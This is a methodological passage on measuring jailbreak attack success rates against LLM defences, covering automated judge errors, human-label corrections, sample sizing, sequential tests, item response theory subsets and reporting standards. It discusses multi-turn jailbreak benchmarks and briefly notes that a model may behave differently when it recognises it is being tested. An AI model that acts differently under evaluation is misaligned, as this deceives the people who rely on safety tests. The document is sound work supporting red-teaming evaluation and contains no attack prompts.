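Song and colleagues compared human labels with two automated judges on a sample of MultiBreak responses. Agreement ranged from 13% to 93%, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the responses. Song and colleagues do not state the sample size, but their figures for agreement, false positives and Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) all fit 149 responses per model. The judges' true-positive rates, which they did not report, can therefore be reconstructed.

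| Model | Harmful according to people | Llama Guard, *t* and *f* | GPT judge, *t* and *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 134 of 149 | 81%, 60% | 4%, 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 of 149 | 81%, 56% | 9%, 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108 of 149 | 91%, 2% | 26%, 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 of 149 | 76%, 18% | 89%, 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 of 149 | 78%, 0% | 92%, 18% |

On this reconstruction, the GPT judge caught only 5 of the DeepSeek model's 134 harmful responses. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the judge's high accuracy on GPT-4.1-mini. Llama Guard's errors were less uneven, although some of its false-positive rates rest on very few harmless responses. The 60% rate is 9 out of 15, and the 0% rate is 0 out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate above 20%.

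The GPT judge flagged 3% of the DeepSeek model's responses in MultiBreak's human check but 27% in the main results. For Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 19% in the human check and 63% in the main results. The judge model may have differed, because the table for the human check names GPT-4.1-mini, while the main experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Until someone explains the gap, the human check is weak evidence about the accuracy of the GPT judge's main results.

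Errors probably vary by subject as well, since two judges agreed far more often on financial theft than on legal advice.

The human check did not cover NBF-LLM or X-Boundary. If Llama Guard judged both as accurately as it judged the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, their reported ASRs of 24.0% and 18.1% would correspond to true rates of about 24.4% and 17.7%. But if its false-positive rate were 9.6% on NBF-LLM's responses and 2.4% on X-Boundary's, the two defences would have the same true ASR. The false-positive rates in the table differ by much more than that.

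### Correcting the rates with human labels

An evaluator who knows *t* and *f* can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate from the reported rate, *q*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. With Llama Guard as the judge, the measured ASR for Llama-3.1-8B on the full MultiBreak set was 68.2%, which the correction raises to about 74.5%. For the DeepSeek model, the correction raises the measured ASR from 83.3% to 109%. The judge flags harmful and harmless responses from that model at such similar rates that small errors in *t* and *f* change the result a lot.

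The interval for a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in *t* and *f*. If people labelled *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless responses, the variance is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²·*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*t* − *f*)²

For Llama-3.1-8B, the 10,389 conversations alone give a margin of error of about 0.9 points if we treat them as independent. Including the uncertainty from the 149 human labels increases it to about 5 points. More labels would reduce this margin, but another 10,000 conversations would barely change it. To compare defences, the evaluator calculates a corrected rate and its variance for each one, then adds the variances. If conversations share intents, a bootstrap that resamples whole intents, along with their labels, is safer.

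Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. This is enough to reveal that a judge is useless on a defence's responses, but not to rule out smaller problems, since 2 false alarms in 100 harmless responses give a 95% interval for *f* of about 0.2% to 7%. The responses must be a random sample from each defence, and the reviewers shouldn't know which defence produced them.

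Human judges make mistakes too. Two experts who labelled 700 responses for Huang and colleagues agreed on 93.4% of them. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was wrong about 3.4% of the time. This error rate matters little when a defence fails in 20% of conversations, but when it fails in only 1%, false failures could outnumber real ones. When failures are rare, a second reviewer should therefore check every apparent failure.

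### Dividing a budget between conversations and labels

The regression estimator that combined human-written and generated conversations can also combine human and automated verdicts. Here *H* is the failure rate based on human verdicts for a random sample of responses, *g* is the judge's rate for the same sample, and *G* is the judge's rate for all responses. The corrected rate is again *H* + λ(*G* − *g*). This uses the labels more efficiently than estimating *t* and *f* separately, and it avoids dividing by *t* − *f*.

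Suppose each conversation costs *c* to run and judge automatically, and each human label costs *h*. If the correlation between human and automated verdicts is *r*, the best share of responses to label is

share = √[(*c*/*h*) × (1 − *r*²)/*r*²]

If two defences both fail about 20% of the time, and the judge has a *t* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.02, then *r* is 0.89. If running and judging a conversation from an existing set costs 10 cents and a label costs $1.67, as in the earlier cost estimate, the best share to label is about one in eight. The table shows what $1,000 per defence would buy if the conversations were independent.

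| Share labelled by people | Conversations per defence | Labels per defence | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 1.8 points, if the judge errs equally on both |
| 1 in 50 | 7,500 | 150 | 6.2 points |
| 1 in 8 | 3,240 | 405 | 4.4 points |
| 2 in 5 | 1,300 | 520 | 5.0 points |
| All | 565 | 565 | 6.7 points |

The figure of 1.8 points assumes that the judge is equally harsh on every defence, which nobody has checked. The other four rows don't depend on this assumption. A less accurate judge requires more labels. If *t* were 0.8 and *f* were 0.1, the best share to label would be more than one in four.

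Labelling a random sample is inefficient when failures are rare, because 100 responses from a defence that fails 1% of the time contain only about one failure. Telling 1% from 0.5% would take about 3,600 labels per defence, even with unlimited conversations. It is much cheaper to have people check every response the judge flags, which removes the false alarms and leaves missed failures as the only errors. The comparison then needs about 5,190 conversations per defence, and the judge would flag about 276 across both defences. At the prices above, the whole test would cost about $1,500, compared with $4,200 for relying on the judge alone and about $16,500 for labelling everything by hand.

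This method still assumes that the judge misses the same share of failures on both defences. If it caught 90% of one defence's failures and 70% of the other's, two equally good defences would appear to fail at different rates. Only about one in a thousand unflagged responses would be a missed failure, so random checks would rarely find one. An evaluator can test the judge more directly by using stronger attacks to collect a few hundred confirmed failures from each defence and measuring how many the judge catches.

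### Using several judges

Adding automated judges costs little compared with collecting human labels. Suppose three judges each have a true-positive rate (*t*) of 0.9 and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 0.02, their errors are independent, and the evaluator uses the majority verdict. The false-positive rate then falls from 2% to about 0.1%, and the number of conversations needed to tell 1% from 0.5% falls from 21,000 to about 5,600. If half of each judge's false alarms occur on responses that all three wrongly flag, the number falls only to about 11,700.

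Judges are likely to share errors because they often have similar training and instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. A majority vote would have repeated the mistake. The researchers recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each system, which would reveal this kind of error.

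More specific instructions can make judges more consistent. The checklists that Huang and colleagues wrote for each question reduced the variance in scores between judge models by at least 76%, and false-positive rates on the difficult responses described above fell to between 4% and 9%. However, writing a checklist for each of MultiBreak's 2,665 intents would take almost 900 hours at 20 minutes each, or about $44,000 at $50 an hour. For a single comparison, that money would usually be better spent on human labels, but the checklists can be reused for every later defence.

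## Running the comparison with fewer conversations and reporting it

Suppose a company uses defence A and is considering switching to defence B on the same base model. It has a large pool of scripted conversations, four for each intent. The results in this example are invented, but a real team would do the same calculations.

### Fixing the plan and running a pilot

The team first writes down what it will measure and which results would lead to which decision. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, target rates, sampling method and decision criteria in advance, because a team that has already seen the results can reframe the question to fit them.

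Under this plan, the company will switch to B if the whole 95% interval for the gap in ASR favours B and the whole interval for B's extra refusals of harmless requests lies below 3 percentage points. It will reject B if either interval lies entirely on the wrong side of its limit. Any other result counts as undecided. The team decides that an ASR gap of less than 4 points would not justify switching, so it makes the test large enough to detect a 4-point gap.

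The pilot uses 200 conversations, four on each of 50 intents. A fails on 44 of them and B on 34. Only A fails on 20 and only B on 10, so their outcomes differ on 15% of conversations. The intra-cluster correlation (ρ) of the differences is 0.2.

These estimates are rough. The 95% interval is about 10% to 21% for the share of differing outcomes and about 0.05 to 0.35 for ρ. The 5-point gap is even less certain, with an interval from about −2 to 12, so the team should ignore it when choosing the final size. The pilot can also reveal practical problems. If both defences had failed on nearly every conversation, or on almost none, the team would have needed different attacks.

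A paired comparison needs about 735 independent conversations to detect a 4-point gap with 80% power when 15% of outcomes differ. At a ρ of 0.2, running four conversations per intent gives a design effect of 1.6, which raises the requirement to about 1,180 conversations on 294 intents. The team chooses 400 intents and 1,600 conversations because the pilot's estimates are uncertain. This sample is large enough to detect a 3.4-point gap if those estimates are right, or a 3.9-point gap if ρ is 0.35. The team draws the 400 intents at random from those outside the pilot, because a promising pilot result may have influenced the decision to continue.

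### From outcomes to an interval

Both defences then run on all 1,600 conversations.

| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 1,184 | 80 |
| **A fails** | 160 | 176 |

A has an ASR of 21.0% and B has an ASR of 16.0%, a gap of 5.0 points. To get an interval that allows for shared intents, the team uses a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw 400 intents at random from the 400 in the test, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
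2. For every intent drawn, include all four conversations and the outcomes of both defences.
3. Calculate the gap in ASR on this new set.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

In this example, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points. Resampling single conversations instead of whole intents would have given 3.1 to 6.9, which is too narrow because that method treats related conversations as independent. Resampling both defences' outcomes together preserves the benefit of pairing.

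With only a few dozen intents, the cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. It is also unreliable when failures are very rare. If neither defence fails at all, every resample has a gap of zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. An exact method is better in that case.

The interval lies entirely above zero, so B is better than A against these attacks. The true gap could still be 3 points, so the result does not show that B is better by at least 4. A company that needs proof of a 4-point improvement would have to state that requirement in the plan and run a larger test.

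### The matching test on harmless requests

A defence that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the team also needs to know how often each defence refuses harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always evaluate ASR and these refusals together, and note that many papers on defences report only general capability benchmarks alongside safety.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared benchmark results across 134 models. Models that did well on two common tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.77 and −0.67). A low ASR may therefore mean only that a model refuses many requests, including harmless ones.

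Existing sets of harmless requests may be too easy to show a difference between safety methods. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 5,914 harmless prompts pooled from public over-refusal benchmarks and found that the classic sets were close to saturated. Existing sets are also mostly single-turn, so harmless conversations with the same structure as the attacks are a better match.

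The team also has to define a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts the last two as refusals. It uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest and averages the two refusal rates, so each XSTest prompt has about four and a half times the weight of an OR-Bench prompt. If a defence includes a filter that blocks messages, blocks should also count as refusals, because the user gets no answer.

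In the example, the team writes one harmless conversation for each of the 400 intents. A refuses 20 of them (5.0%) and B refuses 26 (6.5%). A alone refuses 10 and B alone refuses 16. B's refusal rate is 1.5 points higher, with an interval from about −1.0 to 4.0 points. The interval includes 3 points, so the second condition is not met and the verdict under the plan is undecided.

The test on harmless conversations was too small. Even if B refused no more often than A, the team would have needed about 570 of these conversations for an 80% chance of ruling out that B refuses 3 points more often. If B really refuses 1.5 points more often, the team would have needed about 2,260. Single-turn harmless prompts could supplement them and need only one reply each, but they wouldn't test how the defences handle long conversations.

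### Stopping early without creating false findings

If a team adds more conversations after an undecided result and tests again without a rule for doing so, the risk of a false finding increases, because each test is another opportunity for a significant gap to arise by chance. If two defences are equally good and the team tests at the 5% level after each equal batch, the probability of at least one significant result is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. It approaches 100% as the team keeps adding batches.

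A *sequential test* allows several looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold for each one in advance. A common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. With five looks at the 400 intents, one after every 80, the thresholds are as follows.

| Intents completed | Stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.000005 |
| 160 | 0.001 |
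| 240 | 0.008 |
| 320 | 0.023 |
| 400 | 0.041 |

The overall risk of a false finding stays at 5%, and the maximum sample needs to be only about 3% larger to keep the same power. If the gap in the example had been near 5 points throughout, the team could have stopped the ASR test after 240 intents and saved 640 conversations per defence. When the true gap is the size the test was planned for, the average saving is about a fifth. However, the gap measured at an early stop tends to be too large, because a lucky run makes stopping more likely.

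Other methods let the evaluator check the results after every conversation. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with $1 and, whenever exactly one of the two defences fails, bets part of the money that it was A. If the defences are equally good, the bets are fair, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at $20 and declare B better with a false-positive risk of at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results.

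If A really fails in two out of three such cases, a gambler who bets a third of their money each time needs about 53 cases on average to reach $20. At the example's 15% rate, that requires about 350 independent conversations. A badly sized bet needs more. If there are several conversations per intent, the evaluator should place one bet per intent, because outcomes within an intent are related.

Tests of this kind can also let the evaluator change what they sample. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a framework that doesn't require the evaluator to specify the subgroups or the sampling strategy beforehand. This would suit a team that wants to investigate a category where B seems weak.

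Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever defence is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian version of this rule and argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid regardless of why data collection ended. That is true of the probabilities calculated from the method's prior assumptions, but a team that stops as soon as a 95% interval excludes zero will still too often report a difference between two equal defences. Stopping at a chosen interval width largely avoids this problem.

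Every early-stopping method depends on the order of the conversations. If the file is sorted by category, a test that stops halfway has covered only half the categories, so the team should shuffle the intents before starting.

### Selecting the conversations that separate systems

The other way to use fewer conversations is to choose more informative ones. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, JBDistill, that builds a small benchmark from a large pool of attacks. It starts with 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. Existing attack methods, four single-turn and four multi-turn, generate prompts for these goals using four small open models. JBDistill then selects 500 prompts according to how many of the four models each one jailbreaks.

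Unlike an ordinary script, the selected item for a multi-turn attack includes the replies of the model the attack was developed on, so every system receives an identical conversation.

Zhang and colleagues measured *effectiveness* as the average ASR over ten other models and *separability* as the share of the 45 model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap. They compared random selection with three rules. The first takes the prompts that succeed against the most models, the second takes the best prompts for each goal in turn, and the third takes one prompt per goal and fills the remaining places in order of success.

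| Selection rule | Single-turn effectiveness | Single-turn separability | Multi-turn effectiveness | Multi-turn separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 46.0% | 68.9% |
| Most models beaten | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Best for each goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 80.0% |

The highest effectiveness was 81.8% for single-turn attacks and 78.1% for multi-turn ones. In the single-turn results, separability falls as effectiveness rises, because prompts that succeed against most models show little difference between them. The most effective set separated only 32 pairs, compared with 39 for random selection, and left out 45 of the 200 goals.

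The multi-turn results don't follow this pattern. The combined rule had the highest effectiveness and the highest separability, while the rule meant to preserve separability had the lowest. With only ten models, these differences amount to a few pairs of models, so they are weak evidence about which rule is best.

JBDistill's rankings were fairly stable. When the researchers built a new single-turn set with none of the original prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Removing a model family from the selection hardly changed the results for related models. But these tests provide little evidence about defences. Llama 3 8B with the RR defence had an ASR of 7.0%, compared with 93.8% for the undefended Llama 3.1 70B. Human red-teamers had got past RR about half the time, so the selected prompts missed most of its weaknesses. The study did not test over-refusal.

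### Item response theory and very small subsets

*Item response theory*, or IRT, is a method from educational testing that estimates how informative each question is. Its usual form for safety tests gives the probability that a model responds safely to an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's overall level of safety, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The information an item provides is *a*²P(1 − P). An item with an *a* of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with an *a* of 0.5 if the model has an even chance of responding safely to each. An item provides about a fifth as much information about a model that responds to it safely 95% of the time as about one that does so half the time.

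In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator updates θ after each reply, then picks the most informative remaining item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 systems. On several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full score. Three fixed tests of 25 items recovered the three main factors behind the results, using less than 2% of the items.

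In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested fixed and adaptive subsets of six benchmarks. Fixed subsets cut the cost by 80% to 99.8%, and adaptive ones by up to 99.9%. The researchers aimed for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark on ten models left out of the fitting.

That standard is too loose for choosing between similar defences. If a subset ranked ten models correctly except that it swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on, its rank correlation would still be 0.94, even though all five of those close comparisons would be wrong. Ten items can place a system roughly on a scale that many other systems have already defined, but they can't show that B's ASR is 5 points lower than A's.

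Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT distinguishes models whose raw safety scores are all close to 100%. On a set of 1,000 items, models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart on the IRT scale. But the first failed 43 items and the second failed one, so the raw counts already distinguish them clearly.

### Whether an old subset works for a new defence

Neither IRT study tested whether a subset chosen using old systems works for new defences. Both held out models at random, so the held-out models came from the same period, and often the same families, as the ones used for selection. A fairer test would select items using models released before some date, then use those items to evaluate defences published after it.

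Some results suggest that performance would get worse. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so much of their apparent quality was luck. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Both halves came from the same pool of models, and new defences may differ from that pool much more than the halves differed from each other.

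A new defence can also change the difficulty of some items and not others. If developers train it against role-play, only the role-play items become easier to resist, and a single level of safety cannot describe the result. A subset made up mostly of role-play items would then overstate the improvement. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes a related problem in capability tests, where errors in different categories can cancel, so the overall score looks accurate even though every category is badly estimated.

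*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) checks a selection method by measuring whether it picks the same questions when the random seed or the training models change. An evaluator can also check whether a new defence fails items that the model predicts it should pass easily, which could be a sign that the old item estimates don't fit that defence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to detect models that had been told to act more cautiously during a test.

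Selected subsets are most useful during development, when a team wants to compare dozens of versions quickly. A random sample of intents is safer for the final comparison because its validity does not depend on how earlier systems behaved.

### Why discrimination matters more than count

Kaur extends the idea of discrimination from single items to whole testing procedures. Suppose a procedure succeeds against an unsafe system with probability *q*₁ and against an acceptable one with probability *q*₀. If it fails in *n* independent runs, the evidence that the system is acceptable is

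*n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Kaur compares a campaign to a fixed set of prompts. For the campaign, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so one failed run gives 3.17 bits. A prompt that draws no harmful answer gives only about 0.0007 bits, so it takes about 4,400 of them to match one failed run.

The formula also shows that a strong attack provides little evidence if it works almost as well on acceptable systems as on unsafe ones. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed runs provide 2.92 bits, less than one run of the better procedure.

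The rates of 90% and 10% are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. Measuring *q*₁ requires a *positive control*, a system known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Developers often build such systems but rarely report how often their tests succeed against them. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable, which is usually what the evaluator is trying to establish. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for *q*₀, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

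Even with good reference systems, the measurement takes many runs. If a procedure succeeded in 18 of 20 runs against the unsafe reference and 2 of 20 against the acceptable one, the 95% intervals for its success rates would be about 68% to 99% and 1% to 32%. If the true rates were 68% and 32%, one failed run would give only 1.1 bits of evidence. The real target may also behave differently from the reference, particularly if it recognises that it is being tested.

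The calculation is for deciding whether one system is acceptable, so it does not directly give the number of runs needed to compare A with B. It does suggest putting more effort into attacks that distinguish good defences from bad ones before enlarging the test set.

### What others need to recompute the result

The table lists the minimum a report should contain, using the worked example.

| Information | Worked example |
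|---|---|
| Trials and grouping | 1,600 scripted conversations, four on each of 400 intents, one try each |
| Outcomes on attacks | Both fail 176, only A fails 160, only B fails 80, neither fails 1,184 |
| Outcomes on harmless requests | Both refuse 10, only A refuses 10, only B refuses 16, neither refuses 364 |
| Gap and interval | 5.0 points, 2.6 to 7.4, from a bootstrap over intents |
| Planned difference and power | 4 points with 80% power |
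| Looks at the results | One, after all conversations |
| Selection | Random sample of intents not used in the pilot |

Readers can recalculate the ASRs and an ordinary paired test from the four counts for attacks, but not ρ or the clustered interval. To make those reproducible too, the team can publish a file with one row per conversation, containing a code for the intent, the harm category, the verdict on each defence and any human label. It contains no adversarial text, so the team can release it even if the conversations must stay private.

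Researchers also have to identify the judge and the exact systems they used. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings, such as different prompt formats and numerical precisions. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it was 47% without a system prompt. If a report omits such details, other teams might be unable to replicate its results, even if it includes every count.

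If the team used only part of a public benchmark, it should list the items and explain how it chose them. Beyer and colleagues point out that an undocumented subset saves one team money but forces later researchers to rerun every earlier defence on their own selection. Public benchmarks also change, so the report should give the version, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does by fixing the revision of each over-refusal set.
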